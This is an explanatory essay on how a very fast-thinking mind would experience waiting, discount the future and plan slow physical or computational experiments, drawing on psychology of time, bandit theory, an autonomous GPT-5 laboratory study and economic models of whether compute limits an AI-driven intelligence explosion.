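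Simulation is less attractive when the mind wants to learn something new about the physical world. A simulated cell culture can show only what follows from its model, and somebody has to test that model against real cells. Detailed simulations can also be slower than the things they imitate. Simulating every atom of a protein in water may take a day of computing to cover a microsecond, so watching the real protein is much quicker. A fast mind would still need some physical experiments, and it would have to choose them carefully.

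Quick thinking also helps with some physical work even when the machinery is slow. Sandberg's example is the airbag, whose control unit has to decide whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. At a ratio of 500, that is 7.5 to 15 subjective seconds, enough to consider the evidence with some care. Simple electronics could already meet the deadline in the early 1970s, and he says that faster processors have since mostly allowed more sophisticated decisions. Japan's earthquake warning system similarly uses the few seconds before the shaking arrives to stop trains. Such jobs need a lot of thinking before one well-timed action, and a slow actuator is no obstacle if the action starts early enough.

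A fast mind might also change its own speed. *Fast Em Bosses* predicts that emulations in charge of physical systems will run at speeds that suit those systems, because extra speed costs money. An emulation operating an ordinary robot could slow to human speed for the job, pay roughly a five-hundredth as much for computing, and see a dropped cup hit the floor in half a second.

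## Waiting, impatience and discounting the future

An emulation operating an ordinary robot can avoid a long wait for the robot's arm by slowing to human speed. It could also keep thinking while the arm moves, turn to other work, or be paused until the arm finishes. These choices differ in how long the wait might feel, what it costs, and whether the emulation can react if something goes wrong.

### Four ways to wait

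Suppose a mind that runs 500 times faster than the physical world has started an eight-hour experiment. If it thinks about the experiment throughout, it has 4,000 hours of thought to fill. It might use the first few hundred to plan for every likely result. After that it would probably repeat itself, and if it could be bored, it would be bored for months.

A fast mind waiting on the physical world could fill the time with work that moves at the mind's own pace, such as a mathematical proof. It would do just as much thinking during the wait, so on a theory that ties subjective time to speed of thought, the wait may feel just as long, but it need not be tedious.

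A fast mind could also slow down while it waits. An eight-hour wait lasts eight hours of its own time at human speed, and eight minutes at a sixtieth of human speed. Slowing down saves money on computation, but the cost of memory limits the savings. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, setting out Hanson's reasoning, explains that the memory holding an emulation's brain costs about the same at any speed. Suppose, with invented prices, that running at 500 times human speed costs $100 an hour for computation and $1 for memory. At human speed the total falls to $1.20, and halving that speed saves only another 10 cents.

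In suspended waiting, the hardware saves the mind's state, stops running the mind, and loads the same state when the experiment ends. The mind's next thought follows directly on its last one. No thoughts or experiential frames occur in between, no internal clock counts pulses, and the mind has nothing from the interval to look back on. The theories of felt duration disagree about many cases, but they all imply that this wait has a felt length of zero. This holds whether or not a halt makes the mind's overall speed unclear.

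| Way to wait | The mind's own time in eight hours | Could it feel long? | Could it be tedious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking about the experiment | 4,000 hours | yes | yes, once the mind runs out of useful thoughts |
| Doing other work | 4,000 hours | yes | only if the work is |
| Slowing to human speed | 8 hours | about as long as for a person | yes |
| Suspended waiting | none | no | no |

A mind suspended while it waits must rely on something external to wake it, and if the alarm fails, the mind cannot notice that it has slept too long. A slowed mind can still keep watch, but its reactions slow too. At a sixtieth of human speed, a reaction that takes a person 0.2 seconds would take 12 seconds.

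### What makes a wait long for people

People judge a wait longer when they attend to time and shorter when something distracts them. In a 1976 experiment by Hicks and colleagues, which Phillips describes in *Attention to the Passage of Time* (2012), people dealt cards for 42 seconds, knowing they would have to estimate the time. Those who dealt the cards into one pile estimated 53 seconds on average, those who sorted them by colour 43, and those who sorted by suit 31.

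Other psychologists tested the saying that a watched pot never boils. Participants watched a beaker of liquid on an electric burner for four and a half minutes. For some, the liquid began to boil in the last 30 seconds, or the experimenters asked unrelated questions. These events made the interval seem shorter to people who knew they would have to judge its length, but longer to people who learned this only afterwards, perhaps because they had more to remember. By analogy, a wait filled with varied work might seem short to a fast mind at the time but long in hindsight.

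Phillips argues that attending to time can't mean attending to change, because a beaker that isn't boiling hardly changes, whereas music changes constantly and yet people judge a melody shorter than an unmelodic sound of the same length. Attending to time also doesn't seem to be like attending to a colour, because timing doesn't make people worse at visual search, even though visual search makes them worse at timing. Timing and mental arithmetic interfere with each other, which suggests that timing draws on the same resources as thought.

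He therefore proposes that attending to time is the same thing as conscious thinking. On this view, a hard task shortens a wait because most of the work happens unconsciously and only the results become conscious, whereas someone with nothing to do has a mind full of passing ideas. He calls his explanations highly speculative. If he is right, working on something else would shorten a fast mind's wait only if much of that work happened unconsciously, as it seems to in people.

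Boredom also makes time drag. Wolff, Özay-Otgonbayar and colleagues (2025), in *Effort and Boredom Shape Our Experience of Time*, treat boredom as a signal that an activity isn't rewarding enough. They cite a waiting-room study in which boredom was more closely related to how slowly time seemed to pass than to how long people thought they had waited. *Effect of task nature during short digital deprivation on time perception* reports a similar pattern. One of its three groups was more bored than the others and felt time pass more slowly, but the groups' estimates of the wait did not clearly differ, and all were too short.

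Boredom can also come from an inference about why time feels slow. *On the Function of Boredom* describes an experiment in which people worked for 20 minutes in front of a rigged clock. They reported more boredom when it showed that 10 minutes had passed than when it showed 30. The suggested explanation is that people who saw 10 minutes felt that more time had passed and put this down to the task being dull.

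Having nothing to do doesn't always bore people. Pfeifer and Wittmann (2020), in *Waiting, Thinking, and Feeling*, review a study in which 82 students waited alone for seven and a half minutes, without phones or books, believing that the researcher was setting up a computer. The more irritated and agitated students overestimated the wait and felt time pass more slowly. In another study, researchers asked 64 students to occupy themselves with their thoughts for six and a half minutes. These students reported almost no boredom, about 10 on a scale of 100, and felt time pass fairly quickly. The studies took place in different countries, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that being asked to think is easier to bear than being kept waiting. The second result also fits poorly with Phillips's proposal, which implies that a few minutes of thinking should have seemed long.

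The evidence that uncertainty makes a wait feel longer is more mixed. In *Beyond the Queue*, a study of breast cancer patients' stories, time seems to drag while they wait for scan results. One patient describes a whole day at home, startled by every sound of the phone. But she was uncertain about her health as well as about when the call would come. *Optimizing waiting experience*, an experiment on ride-hailing drivers' waits for passengers, found that a countdown did not change how long people thought they had waited. Entertainment cut the average estimate from 83 seconds to 67. The students who sat with their thoughts did not know when the silence would end either, and most seem not to have minded.

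### Whether a fast mind would be impatient

An emulation would probably inherit all these human tendencies, and a wall clock could make them worse. An emulation that had just jumped from human speed to 500 times that speed might see that only 36 seconds had passed after what seemed like five hours. It would be in the position of the people with the slow clock, and might conclude that the wait was unbearable. An emulation that had always run fast would expect the clock to move that slowly.

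A mind of another design could have or lack each tendency. Software that has to wait can set an alarm and stop attending to time. Boredom would be riskier to leave out, because it signals that further thinking is no longer useful. Without some such signal, a mind could spend five and a half months going over one plan. But its designers could give it a rule to stop when further thought no longer improved the plan, and following the rule need not feel unpleasant.

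Uncertainty about when a wait will end affects every mind, because it concerns the experiment rather than the observer. A mind that doesn't know when a cell culture will be ready has to decide when to check it, whether or not the uncertainty irritates that mind.

Impatience depends on how a mind is built as well as how fast it runs. Speed determines how many thoughts fit into a wait, but a mind is impatient only if it dislikes waiting or wants things sooner. A chess program may examine millions of positions while its opponent thinks, without wanting the opponent to hurry. Emulations of a patient and an impatient person could run at the same speed and still respond differently to a wait for results. The patient one might write a novel while the other kept asking whether the results had arrived.

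### Discounting in two units of time

A mind can also be impatient in its choices, even if waiting feels like nothing to it. Discounting means giving a later good less weight than the same good now. In the simplest version, the weight falls at a constant rate. If the rate is *r* and the delay is *t*, a good is worth

*e*⁻ʳᵗ

times what it would be worth now, where *e* is about 2.718. With a rate of 3 per cent a year, a good a year away keeps *e* to the power −0.03 of its value, or 97 per cent.

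A person can apply a yearly discount rate to calendar years or to years of their own life and get the same result. A mind running 500 times faster than the physical world lives through 500 years in each calendar year. If it discounts at 3 per cent for each of those years, a good one calendar year away is worth *e*⁻¹⁵, or about 3 ten-millionths, of the same good now.

| Delay by the clock | Value at 3% a calendar year | Value at 3% a year of the mind's own time |
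|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | almost 100% | 98.6% |
| 1 week | 99.9% | 75% |
| 1 month | 99.8% | 29% |
| 1 year | 97% | 0.00003% |

A delay of 23 years halves the present value of a good at the calendar-year rate, but a delay of 17 days is enough at the own-time rate. A mind that discounted by its own time would give up three million goods next year to have one today. It would borrow at almost any interest rate, so it could easily end up in debt to slower minds.

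### Which unit is rational

The case for discounting by clock time is strongest when the reason for discounting is external, such as a risk that the good will be lost. *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* gives the example of Annie, a labradoodle who would rather eat her liver cake now than later. If she expects the cake to go stale or someone else to eat it, she only appears biased towards the present, because she isn't valuing a later cake less merely for being later. Similarly, if a good has a 3 per cent chance each year of being destroyed by fire, its chance of surviving the year is 97 per cent however fast an observer thinks.

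Some hazards do depend on the mind's own time. Five hundred years of thinking could change what a mind wants, so it might reasonably doubt that it will still care about a good by the time the good arrives. If computing introduces errors into its memory, those errors will also accumulate as it thinks.

The case for the mind's own time rests on pure impatience, which is caring less about a good just because it comes later. If the mind is impatient about how much it must live through first, 500 years of thought seem the right measure of the delay. The philosopher David Lewis's notion of personal time, which the time-travel paper borrows, doesn't settle the matter, because it was meant for cases in which everything on board keeps the same time. A traveller who goes back 300 years in a five-minute trip ages five minutes by both her wristwatch and her digestion, but a fast mind lives through far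 more time in thought than its watch records.

If a mind discounts by its own time, a change in its speed can also change its choices. Suppose it can have one good today or two in 30 days, and it discounts at 3 per cent a year of its own time. Running 500 times faster than a human, it values the two later goods at about 0.58 of a good now, so it takes the one today. At human speed it values them at almost two, so it waits. A mind on shared hardware might therefore reverse its plans because busy servers had slowed it down, although the goods had not changed.

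Suspending the mind is also a loophole. If the hardware halts it for a year, none of its own time passes, so a benefit a year away keeps its full value under this way of discounting. This seems too easy, but a defender could compare the mind to a child who goes to bed early on Christmas Eve. She knows when morning will come and just wants to avoid the hours in between. The mind still faces hazards while it is off, including the chance that nobody turns it back on.

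A mind could discount for hazards by calendar time and for impatience by its own subjective time. If the rates are 2 per cent a calendar year for hazards and 0.1 per cent a subjective year for impatience, then for a mind running 500 times faster than the physical world, impatience amounts to 50 per cent a calendar year. A good one calendar year away is then worth *e* to the power −0.52, or 59 per cent of a good now. Even a small amount of human impatience could therefore dominate a fast mind's decisions.

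Philosophers known as time neutralists think pure impatience is irrational for everyone, because the date of a good is an arbitrary reason to care less about it. Many social scientists, however, accept steady discounting as rational. The philosopher Craig Callender objects that the neutralists' argument relies on the existence of pure time preferences, but *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* denies that it does. If the neutralists are right, the rate of pure impatience should be zero, which is the same in subjective time and clock time. The choice between them would then matter only for the other reasons to discount, most of which depend on clock time.

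The choice of unit affects which projects a fast mind would undertake. In his review of faster computing, Sandberg points out that speeding up raises the opportunity cost of time, since each hour of waiting displaces more work, and that long projects can fall outside the horizon of an agent that discounts quickly. If an eight-hour experiment stops all its other work, the mind loses 4,000 hours of thought. The loss is much smaller if the mind can do other work while it waits, or if its hardware can run something else while it is suspended. The effect of discounting is harder to avoid. A mind that discounted at 3 per cent a year of its own time would start a year-long drug trial only if the benefit were more than three million times the cost. This would be true even if the mind slept comfortably through the trial, unless it also stopped counting the months it slept.

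### When starting later finishes sooner

Sometimes waiting is the quickest way to finish. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked this out, half in jest, for a researcher who can afford one computer. They assumed Moore's law in the form that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months. If a job would take *N* months on a machine bought today, and the researcher waits *s* months before buying one, the job finishes after

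*s* + *N*/2ᵈ

months, where *d* = *s*/18 is the number of doublings during the wait. Take a job that would need 60 months on today's machine.

| Months of waiting | Months of computing | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 | 37.8 | 49.8 |
| 22 | 25.7 | 47.7 |
| 36 | 15 | 51 |
| 54 | 7.5 | 61.5 |

If a computation would take 60 months on today's machine, the best plan is to wait 22 months before starting, which finishes it a year sooner than starting at once. Each month of waiting adds a month to the total but makes the new machine about one twenty-sixth faster, so waiting helps as long as the computation would still take more than 26 months. For a computation that would take *N* months on today's machine, the best wait is 26 ln(*N*/26) months. If *N* is less than 26, the computation should start at once.

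For a mind on hardware, thinking is a computation. If it experiences 500 years for each calendar year, 26 months of running time contain about 1,080 years of its own thought, so it should put off only problems that would take it longer than that. If it suspended itself until better hardware arrived, it would finish such a problem earlier by the clock, after the same amount of thought.

The result depends on hardware improving at a steady pace and on the researcher buying a single machine. *Simulations* (2012), which makes the same argument, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If the researcher could move the job to the newest hardware every month at no extra cost, starting immediately would always be best, and the 60-month job would take about 31 months.

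## Planning when thinking is cheap and experiments are slow

Better hardware speeds up computing, but most research also involves waiting for the physical world. Suppose a project takes a person 100 days, 30 of them thinking and 70 waiting for experiments. A mind that runs 500 times faster would finish the thinking in about 86 minutes, but the project would still take just over 70 days.

### What faster thinking can save

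If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project and runs *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

In this example *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 500, which gives 1 / (0.7 + 0.0006), or 1.43. Engineers call this formula Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the same point in 1967 about programs that benefit only partly from extra processors.

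| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up at a ratio of 10 | Speed-up at a ratio of 500 | Speed-up if thinking took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 83 | 100 |

A mind ten times faster than a person would finish the 100-day project in 73 days. Making that mind another fifty times faster would save only three more days.

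The formula assumes that the fast mind runs the same experiments as a person, in the same order. But people choose experiments partly to reduce how much thinking they have to do, and a mind that can easily do more thinking could choose differently. It could skip some experiments, start others earlier, and run many in parallel that a person would run one after another.

Simulation can replace some experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate designs, of which 10 work. A simulation that passes 90 per cent of the working designs and 5 per cent of the others would leave about 59 to test, including nine of the ten that work. This works only where accurate simulations exist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up research most in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and less in drug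 development and high-energy particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

### Preparing for every result

A fast mind can also use a wait to decide what to do after each possible result. Suppose an eight-hour experiment has four possible results and gives the mind 4,000 subjective hours to think. If planning a response takes ten of those hours, the mind has time to plan for every sequence of results in this experiment and the next three. That requires 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 plans, or 3,400 hours of thought.

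Planning for a guessed result while the experiment runs saves a fast mind little time. A person who guessed correctly and planned for the whole wait would save eight hours, but the fast mind saves only 72 seconds, because ten subjective hours of its thinking take only that long.

Planning ahead helps a fast mind more with steps that thought can't speed up. If the next step needs a cell culture that takes three days to grow, the mind can start the culture before it knows whether it will need it. If an eight-hour experiment will determine which of four cultures the next step needs, the mind could start all four alongside the experiment, saving eight hours and discarding three cultures. Speculative decoding also risks wasted work, because a small model drafts tokens that a large model may reject.

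Planning ahead can also show that an experiment isn't worth running, because the mind would take the same next step after every likely result.

### Trading rounds for tests

A round is a set of experiments that start together and whose results all arrive before anyone chooses the next set. Running more experiments in each round can reduce the number of rounds needed.

Suppose a compound kills cells above a threshold dose, which lies somewhere in a range divided into 1,024 narrow bands. Each test exposes one culture to one dose for eight hours and shows whether the threshold is above or below that dose. With one test at a time, the best method is to test the middle dose, discard half the range and repeat. That takes ten rounds, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one band.

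Three simultaneous tests divide the range into four parts and show which part contains the threshold. In general, *k* tests divide it into *k* + 1 parts, so *r* rounds are enough if

(*k* + 1)ʳ ≥ 1,024.

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests | Clock time | The mind's own time at a ratio of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 80 hours | about 4.6 years |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 40 hours | about 2.3 years |
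| 2 | 31 | 62 | 16 hours | about 11 months |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 8 hours | about 5.5 months |

The first cuts in the number of rounds take few extra tests. Going from ten rounds to five takes five more tests and saves 40 hours. Going from five to two takes 47 more tests and saves 24 hours, or about two tests for each hour saved. Going from two to one takes 961 more tests and saves eight hours, or about 120 tests for each hour saved. A planner who knows the price of a test and the value of an hour can work out how many rounds to run.

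Running tests in parallel works only if the planner can specify the later tests in advance and would use the earlier results only to decide where to look next. Breeding a plant for five generations takes five growing seasons however many greenhouses there are, because each generation grows from the seeds of the one before.

### How few rounds are enough

The threshold search is an easy case because its tests never give a wrong answer and the doses have a natural order. Statisticians study a harder case, the multi-armed bandit problem. A player has a fixed number of pulls on several slot machines, called arms, whose average payouts are unknown. Each pull gives information about one arm but might have gone to a better one. The player's regret is how much less they win than someone who pulled the best arm every time. In a medical trial, the arms are treatments, and regret reflects how many patients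 received a worse one.

In the batched version, the player commits to a round of pulls before seeing any of its results. Perchet and colleagues studied this in *Batched bandit problems* (2015) with clinical trials in mind, where two, three or four rounds are common. They found that batching constrains the player only when the number of rounds is much smaller than the logarithm of the number of pulls.

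*Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a regret bound for any number of arms. For a player who makes *T* pulls in *B* rounds, the bound is roughly the *B*th root of *T* times the bound for a player who sees every result immediately. The table shows this for a million pulls, with eight hours for each round.

| Rounds | Multiplier on the regret bound | Clock time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 16 hours |
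| 3 | 100 | 1 day |
| 6 | 10 | 2 days |
| 20 | 2 | just under a week |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | about 913 years |

Twenty rounds are therefore nearly as good as a million, apart from constant factors that the bound leaves out. The player can't use many fewer, because matching the best possible regret takes at least about log *T* / log log *T* rounds.

The number of rounds needed also depends on the target. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) uses a policy that eliminates arms as they prove worse. The policy needs about log *T* rounds to match the best regret for a particular set of arms, but only about log log *T* to match the best guarantee that holds for every set. With logarithms to base 2, log log of a million is about four. The guarantee is easier to match because it must cover the hardest sets of arms, on which even a player who sees every result immediately does badly.

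These results assume that the laboratory can run tens of thousands of tests in a round and that the list of arms doesn't change, but in research the best option may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Regret can also be the wrong thing to minimise, since a laboratory that only wants a good recipe at the end loses little by testing a bad mixture.

The arms in this theory are unrelated, whereas similar recipes usually give similar results. Bayesian optimisation uses that similarity by fitting a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the result of each untried recipe and how uncertain that prediction is, and the method then tests recipes that look good or are highly uncertain. Choosing several recipes to test at once is harder, because the most promising ones tend to be very similar. A common solution is to choose one, pretend it gave the predicted result, and update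 the model before choosing the next. This reduces the uncertainty about similar recipes, so the next choice is usually quite different.

### When to stop thinking

Even thinking that takes very little time and few resources should stop at some point. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that a program should treat each computation as an action with a value. That value is how much the computation is expected to improve the program's eventual choice, minus what the program loses by spending time and resources on it. The program should act as soon as no available computation has a positive value.

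Suppose a laboratory must choose between two experimental designs. Design A is worth $600. Design B has a 20 per cent chance of being worth $750 and an 80 per cent chance of being worth $500, so on average it is worth $550. Without further analysis, the laboratory should choose A. An hour of analysis would reveal B's worth, and in the 20 per cent of cases where B is better, the laboratory would gain $150 by switching. The analysis is therefore worth 0.2 × $150 = $30, before subtracting its cost.

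If each hour of delay costs the laboratory $100, a person should skip the analysis and run A. For a mind at a ratio of 500, the hour of analysis takes 7.2 seconds of clock time, and the delay costs 20 cents. Even if running the mind costs another $100 per clock hour, the total is 40 cents, so it should do the analysis.

Suppose that B could never be worth more than $590. Finding its exact worth wouldn't change the choice, so the analysis isn't worth paying for at any price. The rule therefore gives a fast mind a reason to stop going over a finished plan during a long experiment. The extra thinking wouldn't delay anything, but the computing still costs money, and further thought eventually stops changing what the mind will do.

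The rule is hard to apply exactly, because working out the value of a computation also takes computation. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by valuing computations one step at a time, as if the program would act immediately afterwards. This can make a program stop too early, when two steps together would change its choice but neither would alone.

### Why thought can't replace missing information

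In the threshold search, the 1,024 bands were equally likely at the start, so finding the right one takes ten bits of information, or ten yes-or-no answers. One test gives at most one bit. Three simultaneous tests have four possible outcomes and give two bits, and 31 tests have 32 possible outcomes and give five. Thinking longer doesn't change these numbers. If the mind knows nothing that bears on where the threshold is, 500 years of thinking won't improve its estimate.

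Information theory states the general principle. Let *X* be a fact about the world, *Y* the data that a mind has and *Z* any conclusion it draws from *Y* alone. Then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A conclusion can contain no more information about the world than the data behind it.

However, thinking can extract information the mind has but hasn't used. If the compound resembles twenty others whose thresholds are on record, a careful comparison might rule out most of the bands before the first test. This would save several rounds of testing, but only because someone had already measured the other twenty.

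Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner.

### Six rounds in a robotic laboratory

OpenAI's language model GPT-5 has already planned successive rounds of laboratory work. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected it to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, aiming to make a protein more cheaply without living cells. The method mixes DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria and various chemicals. These ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict, and the model had to find a good combination.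 The test protein glows green, so the laboratory could measure the yield from its brightness.

GPT-5 designed experiments on plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies each of 78 mixtures, plus standards and controls. Robots filled the wells, incubated the plates (usually for 20 hours), and measured the glow. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What GPT-5 had to work with |
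|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | only what it had learned in training |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | earlier results and some of the extra ingredients it had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | also the internet, a computer, the paper with the best earlier recipe, and better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | much the same as in round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | much the same, with a scoring guide written by experts to select designs |

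The work took six months. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe, and yielded 27 per cent more. The paper gives the total as 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in one place and as over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in another. The mixtures listed for the six rounds add up to 28,008.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes the result partly to the scale of the testing and describes repeated testing as the bottleneck in much of the life sciences. GPT-5 beat the earlier recipe within three rounds and two months of getting access to the computer and the papers. But the team improved the DNA and the cell extract at the same time, so the jump in round 4 doesn't show how much GPT-5's reasoning contributed. Round 2 is clearer evidence, because GPT-5 had gained only the first round's results and it cut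 the cost while keeping the yield about the same. The comparison with a published recipe also doesn't show how well a simpler search method would have done with the same plates.

Before seeing the earlier paper, GPT-5 anticipated some of its findings. It suggested cheaper building blocks for the genetic material and a sugar, ribose, both of which were important to the earlier recipe's low cost. It proposed more than 20 new ingredients in all, and several ended up in the best mixtures. GPT-5 could produce a good list of candidates by thinking, but lab experiments were needed to find out which ones worked and in what amounts.

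The protein-making reactions took up little of the six months. If all the plates in each round had incubated together for 20 hours, the six waits would have come to five days. During those months, people also bought new ingredients, reworked solutions that the robots couldn't dispense accurately, switched to a different DNA design and improved the cell extract. A faster model would not have shortened any of those jobs, so a version of GPT-5 running 500 times faster would probably not have finished much sooner. Organising the laboratory better might have saved more time.

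Checking designs before running them was worthwhile because a check takes far less time and material than a wasted plate. Software rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out, and only two of the 480 plates had fundamental flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left every mixture with only glucose and ribose, so none of them made protein.

The saving and the yield apply to one protein. When the team used one of the new mixtures to make twelve other proteins, a sensitive test detected nine of them. OpenAI acknowledges that the work still needed experienced people to improve the procedures and handle the ingredients.

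### How far slow experiments hold back fast thinkers

Amodei's essay partly tries to predict how much a very capable AI could speed up science. He imagines millions of copies of a model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He expects their effect to fall somewhere between transforming the world within days and being nearly useless because experiments are slow. He thinks we should ask how much extra intelligence adds, as economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to production. An air force with more pilots than planes gains little from another pilot. Likewise, more intelligence adds little to research that is waiting for cells to grow or for data from an accelerator.

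Amodei still thinks intelligence could speed up biology at least tenfold. By the speed-up formula, even a mind at a ratio of 500 could make a project ten times faster only if thinking originally took up at least 90 per cent of the project's time. Few biology projects involve that much thinking, so his estimate depends on changing which experiments people run and how many projects they run at once.

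His evidence comes from the history of major discoveries. He thinks more than half of biology's progress comes from roughly one discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things. A small number of people make these discoveries, often more than once, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used to edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so more researchers could work on them in parallel.

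The CRISPR example supports his argument, but probably not for the full 25 years, because biologists also had to run experiments to find out how the bacterial system cuts DNA. Parallel work could raise the rate of discovery, but it wouldn't shorten any single project. If ten times as many teams each spend eight years on a cancer drug, ten times as many drugs might arrive, but a patient who needs a particular one would still wait eight years.

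Over longer periods, Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with faster ones on cells. If so, waiting would take up a smaller share of a project.

In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people greatly underestimate how much a good thinker could learn from little data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes pictures. A new picture of about four million bits arrives every ten years. By the second picture, physicists have worked out that it shows objects in a space of five dimensions. Over half a billion years, which is three days for the aliens, people infer the aliens' psychology, get onto their internet and escape into their world.

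Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, but he believes real thinkers fall far short of that limit. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame, though perhaps not as the one it considered most likely.

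The claim is about *thinking of* the theory. The webcam could hardly help to confirm it, because the predictions of Newton and Einstein for a one-metre fall differ by less than a billionth of a metre, far less than a webcam can detect. The frames fit both theories equally well, so a mind that prefers simple explanations would choose Newton's. It would need other data, such as precise records of Mercury's orbit, to find out that Einstein was right.

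The thinkers in the story also get a lot of information. The pictures come from a world with simple laws, and the aliens try to teach people a language. Later, people read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had, but they still need an alien to mix some vials. The story's ratio is about 60 billion, whereas at a ratio of 500, three days contain only about four years of thought.

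Yudkowsky and Amodei agree that thought can't supply missing data, but they disagree about how often the data are already available. Published papers may well contain the clues to the next gene-editing method. In the protein experiments, GPT-5 could suggest ingredients, but finding the best amounts required testing.

### Experiments made of computation

AI research is unusual because its experiments are mostly computations. To test a change to a training method, researchers train a model with it and see whether the model improves. For a large model, this can take months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes a long time to learn whether an improvement to an algorithm made a model better. Even if AI systems take over the thinking in AI research, a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back.

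Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research effort depends equally on computing power *C* and thought *L*, both equal to 1 today. If the elasticity is σ, and *k* stands for (σ − 1)/σ, a standard formula gives the effort as

(½*C*ᵏ + ½*L*ᵏ)¹ᐟᵏ.

The table shows what happens when thought grows 500-fold and computing power stays the same.

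| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 22 times |
| 2.58 | 167 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, this is the same as the speed-up formula for a project that is half thinking. At an elasticity above 1, extra thought can make up for a shortage of computing power, for instance through better-designed experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. But models also grew much larger, so an experiment near the size of the best current model became more expensive relative to salaries. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power,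 the estimate fell to about zero.

The two estimates lead to opposite forecasts. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is below 1, AI researchers with fixed computing power can set off runaway progress only if each advance makes the next one sufficiently easier to find. They find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off runaway progress too.

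The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time would. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote this later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

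Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI research is to accelerating without more computing power or staff. They calculate that, to accelerate this way, each one-point rise in AI capability, on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, though they think the figure has been rising.

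Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also find the evidence on computing power mixed. The limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but that it might if small experiments reliably predict what happens at large scale. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and extra thought might find better ways to do so. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiments out of its model, and warns that the model therefore can't show when a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion.

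Whitfill and Wu's model measures AI labour by how many copies of an AI researcher the available hardware can run. But many slow copies may duplicate one another's work, while one fast mind can use each result before choosing its next experiment. Neither can make a training run finish sooner just by thinking harder. Much of the computing in a three-month run has to happen in sequence, so adding hardware shortens the run only up to a point.

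Chan and colleagues treat such slow steps as a separate obstacle from limited computing power, and say there is no direct evidence of how much they slow progress. They calculate that if research labour kept its estimated historical returns after full automation, and there were no other obstacles, progress could be ten times faster within about a year and a half. During a three-month training run, the field would then make as much progress as it now makes in two and a half years, so the model could be out of date before it was finished. Researchers could avoid some of these waits by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less computing. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go.

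## How language models misjudge the time their work takes

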